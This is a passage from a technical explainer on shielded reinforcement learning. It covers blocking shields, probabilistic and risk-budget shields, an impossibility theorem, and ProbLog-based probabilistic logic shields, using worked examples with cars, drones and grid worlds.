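All four shields are equally safe, but the second stops the car far more often than the fourth. The fourth corresponds to a suggestion by Alshiekh and colleagues, in which the agent ranks its preferred actions and the shield executes the first safe one. In the grid world with the moving opponent, the only agent to find the best path ranked three actions and received no penalty when the shield corrected it.

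A pre-shield works only with an agent that accepts a list of allowed actions, a requirement that *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) explicitly includes in its definition. PPO and deep Q-learning both have versions that accept such a list. A post-shield can be attached to a finished policy without retraining, and the agent needs no information about the shield. However, the post-shield has to stay in place after training, because the agent may never have learned to stop proposing unsafe actions.

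Pre-shields and post-shields also differ in computation time. A pre-shield has to check every action at every step unless the answers are already stored in a table. A post-shield only has to check the action the agent chose and have one safe alternative ready. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that in complex, time-critical situations a prepared fail-safe action may be the only feasible option. It also compares masking, replacement and projection on two control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor. All three methods kept the system safe, and replacement had the best average performance over five learning algorithms. Two tasks are too few to establish a general ranking, but the results show that a simpler method does not necessarily perform worse.

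Neither method removes the drawback of blocking actions. Chen (2023) notes in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* that an agent may find only suboptimal policies if some actions are permanently unavailable in some states.

### When no safe action exists

A correct shield never lets the agent reach a state like (4, 2), but the agent can still end up in one if someone switches the shield on when the car is already there, or if the model is wrong. For example, the model might assume a dry road when the car hits a patch of ice.

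The shield then needs a fallback. Könighofer and colleagues suggest either a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or the safest action available. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) takes the second option. If no action meets the safety requirement, its shield allows the actions with the lowest probability of breaking the rule. This helps when some actions still offer a chance of escape, but it makes no difference at (4, 2), where holding and braking both break the rule with probability 1. Braking would halve the speed of the crash, but the rule x ≤ 4 doesn't distinguish between a hard crash and a gentle one. A designer who cares about this difference has to specify the fallback separately.

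Another problem is a model so pessimistic that hardly any state is safe. Suppose the brakes can fail at any step, leaving the speed unchanged. They could then fail every time, so any moving car may eventually hit the wall. The algorithm removes all ten moving states in five rounds, with (0, 1) removed last. Only the five parked states are left, and in those the shield only allows the car to stay parked. If the car is moving when the shield is switched on, it has no safe action.

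A safety game ignores how unlikely an outcome is, so it treats several brake failures in a row as a possibility even though real brakes almost never fail that way. Könighofer and colleagues write that when no safe action exists, the practical solution is to lower the safety requirements if possible. One way is to tolerate a small probability of harm, and another is to change what counts as a violation. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, designers often settle for "legal" or "passive" safety, which doesn't count unavoidable accidents caused by others as violations. For instance, a stationary car has not broken the rule if another driver runs into it.

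### The cost of a model

The algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the game, so the difficulty is how large the game is and the work of writing it down. One car with five positions and three speeds has 15 states, and six such cars together have 15⁶, or about 11.4 million. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* judges the method of Alshiekh and colleagues applicable only to small discrete state spaces.

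Designers can keep a shield's model small by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety. The model for a delivery drone's shield can omit the temperature and the drone's destination, even though the agent may need both to do its job well. Könighofer and colleagues report that, with such simplifications, shields can handle environments with billions of states, though real applications may need far more.

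Rules about motion add to the computation. Cano and colleagues use models whose states contain only positions, and compute speed from two consecutive positions, acceleration from three and jerk from four. The obvious method is to play the game over sequences of positions, but the number of sequences grows quickly with their length. Cano and colleagues' faster method handles the simplest rules first, because there is no need to examine a vehicle's acceleration if it is already certain to break the speed limit.

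On a grid of about 40 by 40 cells, with limits on speed, acceleration and jerk, the obvious method took 39.7 seconds and the faster method took 1.4 seconds. On a grid of about 470 by 120 cells, with one more limit, the obvious method did not finish within a minute, while the faster method took 19 seconds and used almost a gigabyte of memory. Another instance, with a slightly larger grid and a faster vehicle, exceeded the one-minute limit with every method, even though all these instances have only a single vehicle on a two-dimensional grid.

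### Shields in practice

Researchers first applied shielded reinforcement learning mainly to computer games. Könighofer and colleagues say its use in robotics and autonomous driving has recently begun. They list faster learning as a benefit alongside safety, since the agent doesn't spend time exploring disastrous actions, but warn that a restrictive shield can also slow learning. The open questions they name include how to obtain a reliable model of the world and how to maintain guarantees when that world changes.

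Pranger and Könighofer attribute the limited use of shields to two barriers. The first is software. They know of only one tool for computing shields in probabilistic environments, which they and their colleagues introduced in *TEMPEST* (2021). It runs from the command line, whereas most reinforcement learning research uses Python, so users had to write their own code to read its output and connect it to the agent. The second barrier is that someone has to write a model of the environment in a specialised language that few reinforcement learning researchers know, and decide which details it can safely leave out.

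Their new Python library, TempestPy, largely removes the first barrier. The user supplies a model, a safety property and the highest acceptable risk, which is zero for an absolute guarantee. Before training, the library computes and stores the risk of every action in every state. It then uses Gymnasium, a standard Python interface for training environments, to wrap the environment in a pre-shield or a post-shield. The user usually also has to write a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model.

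To address the second barrier, Pranger and Könighofer offer MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds that generates the models automatically. In one world, the agent has to reach a goal without being caught by an adversary. The shield allowed no risk and assumed that the adversary might make any move open to it. Over five training runs, the shielded agents quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary. The unshielded agents never learned to avoid it effectively, and it kept catching them throughout training.

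Automatic translation works here because the grid worlds are programs whose rules are already written down. Nobody has a comparable description of a city street, so for most real tasks a person still has to build the model and check that it covers everything relevant to safety. TempestPy also stores every state individually, which limits it to small state spaces. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add methods that represent many states at once and to automate translation for more simulators, including one for robotics.

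## Shields for worlds where no action is free of risk

In the safety game of the previous section, a car whose brakes might fail is safe only while it is parked, however rare such failures are. A designer who knows the probability of failure can instead set a limit ν on the *total risk*, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020), Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues suggest limiting an autonomous taxi's probability of colliding with another car to 0.5 percent.

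### The lowest achievable risk

Some risk may be unavoidable, and a shield has to know how much. Let r(s) be the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state that any policy can achieve from state s. If s is unsafe, r(s) = 1. In every other state,

r(s) = min over actions a of Σ T(s, a, s′) · r(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The agent's best option is the action whose next states have the lowest average risk. These equations can have several solutions. For a car that stays parked, for example, the equation only requires r(s) = r(s), which is true of any number. The correct solution is the smallest one.

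*Value iteration* finds this solution by starting with 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others, then repeatedly recalculating each state's value from the current values of its successors. Suppose the brakes fail with probability 0.1 each time the car uses them, leaving the speed unchanged. In state (3, 2), with the car in cell 3 at speed 2, the best action is to brake. If the brakes fail, the car hits the wall. If they work, it arrives in (4, 1) and has to brake again. The first round of value iteration gives 0.1, the risk of hitting the wall on the first braking attempt. The second round adds the risk at (4, 1), which is also 0.1, and gives the final value of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

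| Cell | Lowest risk at speed 0 | At speed 1 | At speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00001 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.109 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

The safety game rejected all ten moving states alike. The table shows that their risks range from one in 100,000 to a certain crash.

Value iteration approaches the true risk from below, so stopping too early makes a state look safer than it is. After one round, (3, 2) appears to have a risk of 0.1 instead of 0.19. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) therefore uses interval iteration, a variant that also provides an upper bound. A shield built on the upper bound is never too lenient, though it may be slightly too strict.

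### Blocking actions much riskier than the best one

The risk of a single action follows from the same numbers. Let

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · r(s′).

This is the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes action a now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. It covers the whole future, whereas the probabilistic logic shields of Yang and colleagues cover only the near future.

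The shield of Jansen and colleagues compares each action's risk with that of the safest action available. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, an earlier version of the paper, give the exact rule. The shield allows action a in state s if

δ · Q(s, a) ≤ r(s),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. With δ = 0.05 it allows actions up to 20 times as risky as the safest one. In state (1, 1), braking has a risk of 0.0001, holding the speed 0.001 and accelerating 0.19. The shield allows holding, which is 10 times as risky as braking, and blocks accelerating, which is 1,900 times as risky.

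Jansen and colleagues chose a relative test because in some states every action is dangerous, and a fixed limit might block them all. The safest action always passes their test, so the shield always leaves the agent a move and never raises the lowest achievable risk.

The researchers tested the shield on the video game Pac-Man and on service robots in a warehouse. They estimated the transition probabilities by watching the agent's opponents in small arenas and counting how often the opponents made each move, given the agent's rough position. The resulting model left out rewards and everything else irrelevant to safety, which made it at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than a full model. In both settings, the shielded agents violated the safety requirement less often, performed better and needed far fewer episodes to learn.

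The relative test works badly when one of the actions carries no risk. A parked car can stay where it is at zero risk, and no positive risk is within any fixed factor of zero. The shield therefore blocks accelerating from (0, 0) for every δ above 0, even though the risk is only 0.0001, and the car never sets off. An additive version of the rule, based on the difference between two risks instead of their ratio, can let the car start.

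### Small risks that add up

Neither version controls the total risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* shows this with an example, adapted here to a parcel drone. The drone passes two corners and then lands. At each corner it can cut through a gap, where it crashes with probability 0.1, or fly around without risk. It crashes on landing with probability 0.1 whatever it does. The limit on total risk is 0.2.

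The lowest achievable risk is 0.1, all of it from the landing. Cutting one corner raises the total to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which is within the limit. A shield with δ = 0.5 allows this at the first corner, because 0.19 is less than twice 0.1. If the drone survives, the risks are the same at the second corner, so the shield allows that shortcut as well. A drone that cuts both corners has a total risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271, which exceeds the limit. The local test depends only on the drone's current position, so it doesn't count the risk already taken.

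A different δ would fix this example but not the general problem. With a limit of 0.1 and δ = 0.5, if the safest action has a risk of 0.1, the shield allows another action with a risk of 0.15, which alone exceeds the limit. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks an action with a risk of 0.01, well within the limit. For every δ strictly between 0 and 1, the paper constructs environments in which each of these errors occurs.

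### Why no shield can be both safe and minimally interfering

With memory, a shield could handle the two corners correctly by allowing the second shortcut only if the drone flew around the first corner. Memory is not enough in general, however. The paper proves that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield can do both of the following:

- keep the total risk of every agent within the limit
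- leave every policy unchanged whose total risk is already within the limit

The shield in this theorem may use the full history of the episode, including the probabilities with which the agent chose its earlier actions. It has no information about what the agent would have done if events had gone differently.

The proof uses an environment with five states. In drone terms, they are the start, positions to the left and right of a restricted airspace, the restricted airspace (the unsafe state) and the customer's house. From the start, the wind carries the drone left or right with probability 0.5 each. From either side, the drone can take a shortcut through the restricted airspace or fly around it. The limit on total risk is 0.5.

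| On the left | On the right | Total risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| fly around | fly around | 0 | yes |
| shortcut | fly around | 0.5 | yes |
| fly around | shortcut | 0.5 | yes |
| shortcut | shortcut | 1 | no |

Suppose a shield has both properties. It has to allow the shortcut on the left, because blocking it would interfere with the policy in the second row, which is within the limit. Because of the third row, it also has to allow the shortcut on the right. But then the shield leaves the policy in the fourth row unchanged, and that policy's drone enters the restricted airspace on every flight. This contradicts the first property, so no such shield exists.

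On a flight where the wind blows left, the shield can't distinguish the second policy from the fourth, because they differ only in what they would have done if the wind had blown right.

The argument also works for other limits if the first step has more outcomes. For a limit of 0.1, suppose the wind carries the drone straight into the restricted airspace with probability 0.05, to each side with probability 0.05, and otherwise to the customer. A policy with one shortcut then has a total risk of 0.1, and a policy with two has a total risk of 0.15. With a limit of 0 the conflict disappears, because a single shortcut breaks the limit whatever the drone would do on the other side, so the shields in the previous section could have both properties. Jansen and colleagues had already remarked in 2020 that there is no notion of a maximally permissive policy for probabilistic guarantees.

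### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Since a shield cannot observe the other branches, it has to make some assumption about them. An *optimistic shield* assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible everywhere except on the path it actually takes. Along that path, the shield adds up the extra risk

Σ Pr(k) · (Q(sₖ, dₖ) − r(sₖ)),

where dₖ is the agent's choice at step k, possibly a random one, Q(sₖ, dₖ) is the average risk of that choice, and Pr(k) is the probability of getting that far. The shield accepts a choice if the sum stays at or below ν − r(s₀), the gap between the limit and the unavoidable risk at the start. Otherwise it restricts the agent to the safest actions.

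For the drone with two corners, the gap is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Cutting the first corner adds 0.09 to the sum. Cutting the second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 and bring the sum to 0.171, which exceeds the gap, so the shield blocks the second cut, a mistake that the local test missed.

An agent that randomises can still exceed the limit. Suppose the drone tosses a coin at the first corner and always cuts the second. The coin toss adds 0.045. Cutting the second corner adds another 0.045 if the drone flew around the first, and 0.0405 if it cut the first. The sum is 0.09 on one path and 0.0855 on the other, so the shield allows everything. But the true total includes both paths, so it is 0.1 + 0.045 + 0.045 + 0.0405 = 0.2305, above the limit of 0.2. The error is larger in the airspace example, because the optimistic shield allows both shortcuts.

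In return, an optimistic shield never interferes with a policy that is within the limit. The extra risk on one path is only part of the policy's total extra risk, so such a policy cannot use up the gap.

A *pessimistic shield* assumes the opposite, that the agent takes the greatest possible risks everywhere else. It allows a risky choice only once the agent has been careful enough to keep the total within the limit even in that worst case. The drone's highest possible risk is 0.271, so it must first reduce this by at least 0.071. Flying around the first corner lowers it to 0.19, a reduction of 0.081, and the drone may then cut the second corner. Cutting the first corner doesn't reduce the highest possible risk, so the shield blocks it, even for a drone that would have flown around the second corner and stayed within the limit at 0.19.

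A pessimistic shield keeps every agent within the limit, but it can be very restrictive. In the airspace example, it blocks both shortcuts. In the paper's experiments, pessimistic shields permitted the same actions as shields that tolerate no avoidable risk.

### Saturated shields

Other shields lie between these two extremes. In the airspace example, a shield could safely allow the left shortcut and block the right one, or the reverse. It could also allow the left shortcut with a probability of up to 0.3 and the right one with up to 0.7, since 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. These shields are *saturated*, meaning that they keep every agent within the limit and could not leave any more policies unchanged without letting some agent exceed it. The paper proves that every MDP has a saturated shield, but it does not show which one suits a particular agent, and the general proof gives no algorithm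 for finding one.

It does offer a way to approach one. The designer starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and goes through a log of choices that the agent wanted to make. For each choice, a program calculates the highest total risk that any agent could reach if the shield allowed this choice too. The shield allows the choice only if that risk is within the limit. The final shield depends on the order of the log. If the left shortcut comes first, the shield will allow it and then reject the right one.

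An *online* version needs no log. It blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it and updates itself after the episode. Updating during the episode would be unsafe. Suppose the wind carries the drone to one side on its first flight. A shield that updated immediately would allow the shortcut on that side, because one shortcut alone is within the limit. It would also allow the other shortcut if the wind carried the drone the other way, so the drone would be certain to enter the restricted airspace.

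The paper tested these shields in simulation. In one task, an agent manages a device's power and tries to serve as many requests as possible before the battery runs out. A greedy agent, which pursued reward without regard for safety, had a probability of 0.479 of reaching an unsafe state within 50 steps. The additive local shield did not reduce this at any of the three limits, while the online shield kept the risk within all of them:

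| Limit on total risk | Risk with additive local shield | Actions it allowed | Risk with online shield | Actions it allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.479 | nearly all | 0.010 | 79.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.479 | nearly all | 0.047 | 83.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.479 | nearly all | 0.062 | 87.0% |

The figures for the online shield are averages over simulated episodes, since a shield that keeps changing is hard to analyse exactly. A shield that tolerated no risk allowed 77.1 percent of actions, so at its strictest limit the online shield gave the agent little extra freedom. Jansen and colleagues' original ratio-based rule also tolerated no risk. Every test environment had a risk-free policy, so the agents were in the same position as the parked car.

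The additive shield could also fail by being too strict. In a small grid with slippery cells and a pit, the greedy agent had a risk of 0.125 without a shield. With a limit of 0.1, the additive shield reduced the risk to 0 but allowed only 2 percent of the agent's actions. The online shield allowed 20.4 percent and kept the risk at 0.1.

Online shields also interfere with agents that don't need them. In a drone delivery task, an agent trained to prefer safe choices had a risk of 0.014 without a shield, far below the limit of 0.2. The online shield still allowed only 81 percent of its actions, while the additive shield allowed nearly all. Online shields also store the choices they have learned to allow, which used up to about 430 megabytes in these tests, compared with a few megabytes for most of the simpler shields. They still handled at least 700 queries per second.

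### Giving the agent a risk budget

A shield can avoid guessing about the other branches if the agent commits itself in advance. This is how the shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues works. Each state comes with a *risk budget* q, the highest probability of ever failing that the agent may still incur from there. The budget at the start is ν. Whenever the agent chooses an action, it also assigns a budget to every possible next state, before it knows which one will occur. The shield enforces two conditions:

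1. The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most the current budget.
2. No state receives a budget below its lowest achievable risk, so an unsafe state always takes a budget of 1.

In the airspace example, the drone starts with a budget of 0.5. It can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, which allows the shortcut only on the left. It can also do the reverse, or assign 0.5 to each side and take each shortcut half the time. Every such division corresponds to one of the saturated shields described above, and the agent can learn which one earns the most reward.

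The budget also accounts for risk already taken. If the drone with two corners cuts the first, the possible crash uses up 0.1 of its budget of 0.2. The remaining 0.1 has to cover the 90 percent chance of reaching the second corner, so the budget there is at most 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.111. Cutting the second corner requires 0.19 and flying around it requires 0.1, so the drone may cut it with a probability of at most 12 percent. If the drone instead flies around the first corner, it reaches the second with the full 0.2 and can always cut it.

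The safety proof follows from the two conditions. The average budget never rises above its starting value, and every failure requires a budget of 1, so the probability of failing cannot exceed the starting budget, whatever the agent has learned so far. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that if the lowest achievable risks are exact, the best policy under the shield achieves as much reward as the best policy within the limit. With approximate values, it achieves nearly as much, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

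The experiments combined the shield with PPO in six small environments, with risk limits between 0.1 and 5 percent. The shielded agents stayed within the limits throughout training, but they usually learned somewhat more slowly than plain PPO. The delay was largest in two grid worlds where the direct route to the goal led too close to lava. Plain PPO found that route immediately, while the shielded agent had to find a longer one. PPO-Lagrangian and another common method, constrained policy optimization, appeared to learn the safety limits, but neither earned a good reward in every environment.

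This shield requires the transition probabilities that matter for safety. In the Pacman environment, the designers could leave the coins out of the safety model, but the model still had more than 100,000 states.

### Learning the risk without a model

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a budget without a model of the environment. Its method, ProSh, limits the expected total cost of harmful events, with later costs discounted, rather than the probability of ever failing. A neural network called the *cost critic* learns to estimate the lowest future cost achievable after each action.

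If the estimated cost of the agent's choice exceeds the current budget, the shield chooses randomly between that action and the safest one, meaning the action with the lowest estimated cost. Suppose the budget is 10, the agent's choice has an estimated cost of 14 and the safest action has an estimated cost of 6. Ignoring discounting, the shield takes the safest action half the time, because 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 6 = 10.

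The guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy. If Δ is its largest error for any action in any state, and γ_c is the discount factor for costs, the expected cost is at most

budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ_c).

With γ_c = 0.99, the second term is 200 times the error, so an error of 0.05 adds 10 to the bound. The guarantee may be very weak early in training, when the critic has seen little data. Starting with a smaller budget leaves a margin for such errors. Even a perfect critic would limit only the average cost, so single episodes could still have much higher costs, as with the cost limits in the first section. The proof that the shield preserves optimal behaviour covers only environments without randomness.

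The researchers tested ProSh on six simulated robot tasks. In two running tasks with a speed limit, its cost stayed below the allowed level throughout training. In two tasks that involved circling inside a boundary, its cost stayed below that level after a short initial period. In the last two, where the robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, the average cost was below the allowed level, but the spread between runs extended above it. The Saute method, which keeps a remaining safety budget for each episode, was safe in both goal tasks but earned very little reward.

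### Shields from estimated probabilities

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) keeps the limit on the probability of failure and estimates the transition probabilities from samples. If the car's brakes fail in 10 of 100 tests, the observed failure rate is 0.1, but the true rate could be higher. The method therefore computes an interval that contains the true rate with high confidence. For these tests, a 95 percent interval of the type used in the paper runs from 0.049 to 0.176.

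The shield then uses the least favourable probabilities in the intervals. If the same interval applies in every state, the lowest achievable risk in (3, 2) rises from 0.19 to 0.32. With 1,000 tests and 100 failures, the interval narrows to between 0.082 and 0.120, and this lowest risk falls to 0.23. More data therefore gives the agent more freedom. The budget rule now requires that the average of the new budgets not exceed the current budget, even under the least favourable probabilities.

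Sampling alone cannot prove that an outcome is impossible, so the designer has to supply either a list of the possible transitions or a minimum probability for any transition that exists. With a minimum probability, enough samples make it unlikely that the data has missed a possible transition.

The experiments used two versions each of three environments, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state. The intervals were wide enough to contain all the true probabilities with 95 percent confidence. Shields built from single estimates often broke the safety limit when samples were scarce. The robust shields stayed within it, but their agents earned less reward with few samples and approached the performance of agents with shields built from the true probabilities only as samples increased. In a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples gave intervals so wide that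 no shield could meet the limit. Each safety measurement used only 15 test episodes, too few to detect rare failures, so the evidence for safety comes mainly from the proof.

The paper calls its shield both *sound* and *optimal*, and its abstract states that the shield admits every safe policy. As the paper defines these terms, the claims are compatible with the theorem that no shield can be safe and also leave every safe policy unchanged. A shield is sound if every policy that obeys it stays within the limit, which matches the theorem's first property. It is optimal if, for every safe policy, some policy that obeys the shield earns at least as much reward, up to a small error. The theorem's second property is stricter, because it requires the shield to leave a safe policy's actions unchanged.

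The two results also differ in what they assume the shield receives from the agent. In the theorem, the shield receives only the actions the agent chooses along the current path. A robust shield also receives a budget for each possible next state. A drone that plans to take the shortcut only on the left can declare this before the wind blows by assigning a budget of 1 to the left and 0 to the right. If it plans to take both shortcuts, no assignment of budgets satisfies the rule.

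A policy trained without the shield outputs actions but no budgets. An engineer could add a fixed rule to supply them, such as always assigning 0.5 to each side. The rule and the budget shield together would form a shield of the kind the theorem covers. It would block the left shortcut half the time, even for a drone that never takes the right shortcut and is already within the limit.

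## Computing the probability that an action is safe

If an image classifier puts the probability of an obstacle ahead at 0.8, most blocking shields have to round this to "obstacle" or "no obstacle" before they can check their rules.

The shield that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2023 uses the 0.8 as it is. It needs a *safety model*, which gives the *action safety* P(safe | s, a), the probability that action a is safe in state s. A blocking shield is the special case in which every action safety is either 0 or 1.

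Like the models behind other shields, a safety model covers only what matters for safety. For a car at a junction, it might cover which sides have obstacles and how likely each action is to cause a collision. It cannot predict the next state. Yang and colleagues write that the safety model's relation to the underlying MDP needs further investigation.

They write the safety model in *ProbLog*, a programming language that combines logical rules with probabilities. They note that a Bayesian network, a more common way to represent dependencies between random variables, could also work.

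### Facts, rules and possible worlds

A logic program consists of facts and rules. A rule has the form `head :- body` and means that the head is true if everything in the body is true, with commas standing for "and". ProbLog also allows facts that hold only with a stated probability. A standard example, which Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2013), in *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas*, use throughout, concerns a house alarm. Slightly shortened, it looks like this:

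```
0.2::earthquake.
0.1::burglary.
0.7::hears(john).
alarm :- earthquake.
alarm :- burglary.
calls(john) :- hears(john), alarm.
```

Each probabilistic fact is either true or false, so three facts allow eight combinations. For each combination, the rules determine which other statements are true, and the result is a *possible world*. ProbLog treats the facts as independent, so the probability of a world is the product of the probability of each fact that is true in it and one minus the probability of each fact that is false.

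| Burglary | Earthquake | John hears the alarm | Probability | John calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.014 | yes |
| yes | yes | no | 0.006 | no |
| yes | no | yes | 0.056 | yes |
| yes | no | no | 0.024 | no |
| no | yes | yes | 0.126 | yes |
| no | yes | no | 0.054 | no |
| no | no | yes | 0.504 | no |
| no | no | no | 0.216 | no |

The probability of a *query* is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which it is true. John calls in three worlds, so P(calls(john)) = 0.014 + 0.056 + 0.126 = 0.196.

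In the seventh world, John would hear an alarm, but none sounds because nothing has set it off. Logic programs make the *closed-world assumption*, under which anything that the facts and rules do not make true is false. The ordinary implication "burglary → alarm" is weaker because it also holds if the alarm sounds for no reason. The closed-world assumption matters for shields because the program treats any danger missing from its rules as absent.

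*Conditioning* keeps only the worlds that agree with the evidence and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. If John has called, three worlds remain, with a total probability of 0.196. The worlds with a burglary account for 0.07 of this, so the call raises the probability of a burglary from 0.1 to 0.07 / 0.196 = 0.357.

Some facts exclude one another. An agent takes only one action at a time, for example, so separate facts for each action would wrongly allow worlds in which it brakes and accelerates at once. ProbLog handles such cases with an *annotated disjunction*, a list of alternatives with their probabilities. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, give the example

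`0.4::earthquake(mild); 0.2::earthquake(severe).`

The semicolon separates the alternatives, and the remaining 0.4 is the probability of no earthquake. An annotated disjunction can also have a body, in which case it applies only when the body is true.

*DeepProbLog* (2018) describes annotated disjunctions as syntactic sugar, because independent facts and ordinary rules can express the same thing. The earthquake example needs only two independent facts. The first is true with probability 0.4 and makes the earthquake mild. If the first is false, the second makes the earthquake severe with probability 1/3, so the probability of a severe earthquake is 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2.

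### The three parts of a shield program

In Yang and colleagues' main example, a self-driving car has stopped at a red light with another vehicle to its right. The shield counts both the light and the vehicle as obstacles. The program has three parts, here with the alternatives and facts reordered:

```
% the policy
0.5::act(accel); 0.2::act(right); 0.1::act(left);
0.1::act(brake); 0.1::act(nothing).

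% the sensor readings
0.2::obstc(left).
0.8::obstc(front).
0.5::obstc(right).

% the safety rules
0.9::crash :- obstc(front), act(accel).
0.4::crash :- obstc(left), act(left).
0.4::crash :- obstc(right), act(right).
safe :- not(crash).
```

The policy is an annotated disjunction because the car takes exactly one action. The sensor readings are probabilistic facts about the state attributes that matter for safety. The safety rules describe what can go wrong, and a number in front of a rule is the probability that its head follows when its body is true. For example, accelerating toward an obstacle causes a crash 90 percent of the time. The numbers for the turning rules come from the first author's walk-through of the example in AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023).

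To find the action safety of accelerating, the program conditions on act(accel). The worlds in which the car accelerates have a total probability of 0.5. Within them, an obstacle is in front with probability 0.8 and causes a crash with probability 0.9, so the car crashes with probability 0.72. The worlds in which it accelerates and stays safe therefore have a total probability of 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14, and

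P(safe | accel) = 0.14 / 0.5 = 0.28.

The policy's 0.5 cancels out. Accelerating has the same action safety for an agent that almost never does it, as long as its probability isn't exactly zero. The other actions work the same way:

| Action | Probability of a crash | Action safety |
|---|---|---|
| accelerate | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.28 |
| turn right | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.80 |
| turn left | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.92 |
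| brake | 0 | 1 |
| do nothing | 0 | 1 |

These values depend on the rules as much as on the sensors. If turning into an obstacle always caused a crash, turning right would have an action safety of 0.5 and turning left 0.8. Braking and doing nothing count as perfectly safe only because no rule connects them to a crash, although in real traffic a car that brakes suddenly may be hit from behind.

Different queries to the same program give the policy safety and the shielded policy, which the agent uses in place of its own.

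A probabilistic shield preserves differences in risk that rounding would remove. In one of Yang and colleagues' test environments, an agent moves through a grid with fires, and sensors estimate the probability that each neighbouring cell is on fire. Suppose the readings are 0.6 for the cell above, 0.4 for the cell on the right and 0.1 for the other two. Moving into a fire is a crash, so the probability that an action is safe is 0.4 for up, 0.6 for right and 0.9 for left and down. A blocking shield rounds the readings to 1, 0, 0 and 0. It forbids moving up and treats moving right as no riskier than moving left, although a fire is four times as likely on the right.

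### Probabilities from neural networks

The probabilities in the first two parts of the program change at every step, while the rules stay the same. Two neural networks compute these probabilities from the current state, such as a camera image. The policy network outputs the probabilities of the actions, and the sensor network outputs those of the obstacles.

This idea comes from DeepProbLog, an extension of ProbLog in which a neural network can provide the probability of a fact. *Semirings for Probabilistic and Neuro-Symbolic Logic Programming* (2024) calls such a fact a *neural fact*. The network computes the probability from its input, so it is not a fixed value or a single adjustable number. A network can also provide the probabilities for a whole annotated disjunction if its outputs add up to 1. *Neural predicate* is the general term for a logical statement whose probabilities come from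 a network.

Manhaeve and colleagues demonstrate this with sums of handwritten digits. A network reads each image and a rule adds the two digits, so the network doesn't have to learn addition. Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1, and the second image a probability of 0.2 of being a 0 and 0.6 of being a 1. The sum is 1 if the digits are 0 and 1 in either order, so its probability is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.5.

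In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the sensors were small image-recognition networks with four convolutional layers. The researchers trained them on 3,000 randomly generated images for each grid world and 2,000 for a racing game, choosing these amounts to reach an accuracy above 99 percent on 100 further images. They then kept the sensors fixed while the agent learned its policy.

### From program to circuit

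Listing every world quickly becomes impractical because each additional sensor doubles the number of worlds. The small car program already has 320, the product of five actions, eight combinations of obstacles, and eight combinations of whether each of the three crash rules takes effect when its body is true.

ProbLog avoids the list by turning the program into a *circuit*, a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications. Manhaeve and colleagues describe four steps:

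1. Ground the rules, replacing variables with objects, and keep only what affects the query. In the full alarm program, a neighbour called Mary may also hear the alarm, but ProbLog ignores her when the query is whether John calls.
2. Rewrite the rules as one propositional formula. For the alarm example this is calls(john) ↔ hears(john) ∧ (burglary ∨ earthquake).
3. Transform the formula so that its probability is easy to compute. This step is *knowledge compilation*.
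4. Replace each "or" with an addition and each "and" with a multiplication, and put the probabilities of the facts, or of their negations, at the inputs.

Step 3 is necessary because probabilities can be added only when the alternatives exclude one another. For "burglary or earthquake", addition gives 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, which counts the worlds with both events twice. The compiler can rewrite the formula as "burglary, or no burglary and an earthquake". These alternatives cannot both be true, so addition gives the correct result, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. The parts of each "and" must also share no facts, because otherwise they might not be independent.

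Yang and colleagues illustrate compilation with a small program for a game with ghosts. The agent moves left with probability 0.6, moves right with 0.2 and does nothing with 0.2. There is a ghost on the left with probability 0.8 and one on the right with 0.1, and moving toward a ghost is a crash. A circuit for the probability of being safe needs only a few operations:

- Multiply the probability of moving left, 0.6, by the probability that there is no ghost on the left, 0.2. The result is 0.12.
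- Multiply the probability of moving right, 0.2, by the probability that there is no ghost on the right, 0.9. The result is 0.18.
- Add these two numbers to the probability of doing nothing, 0.2. The result is 0.5.

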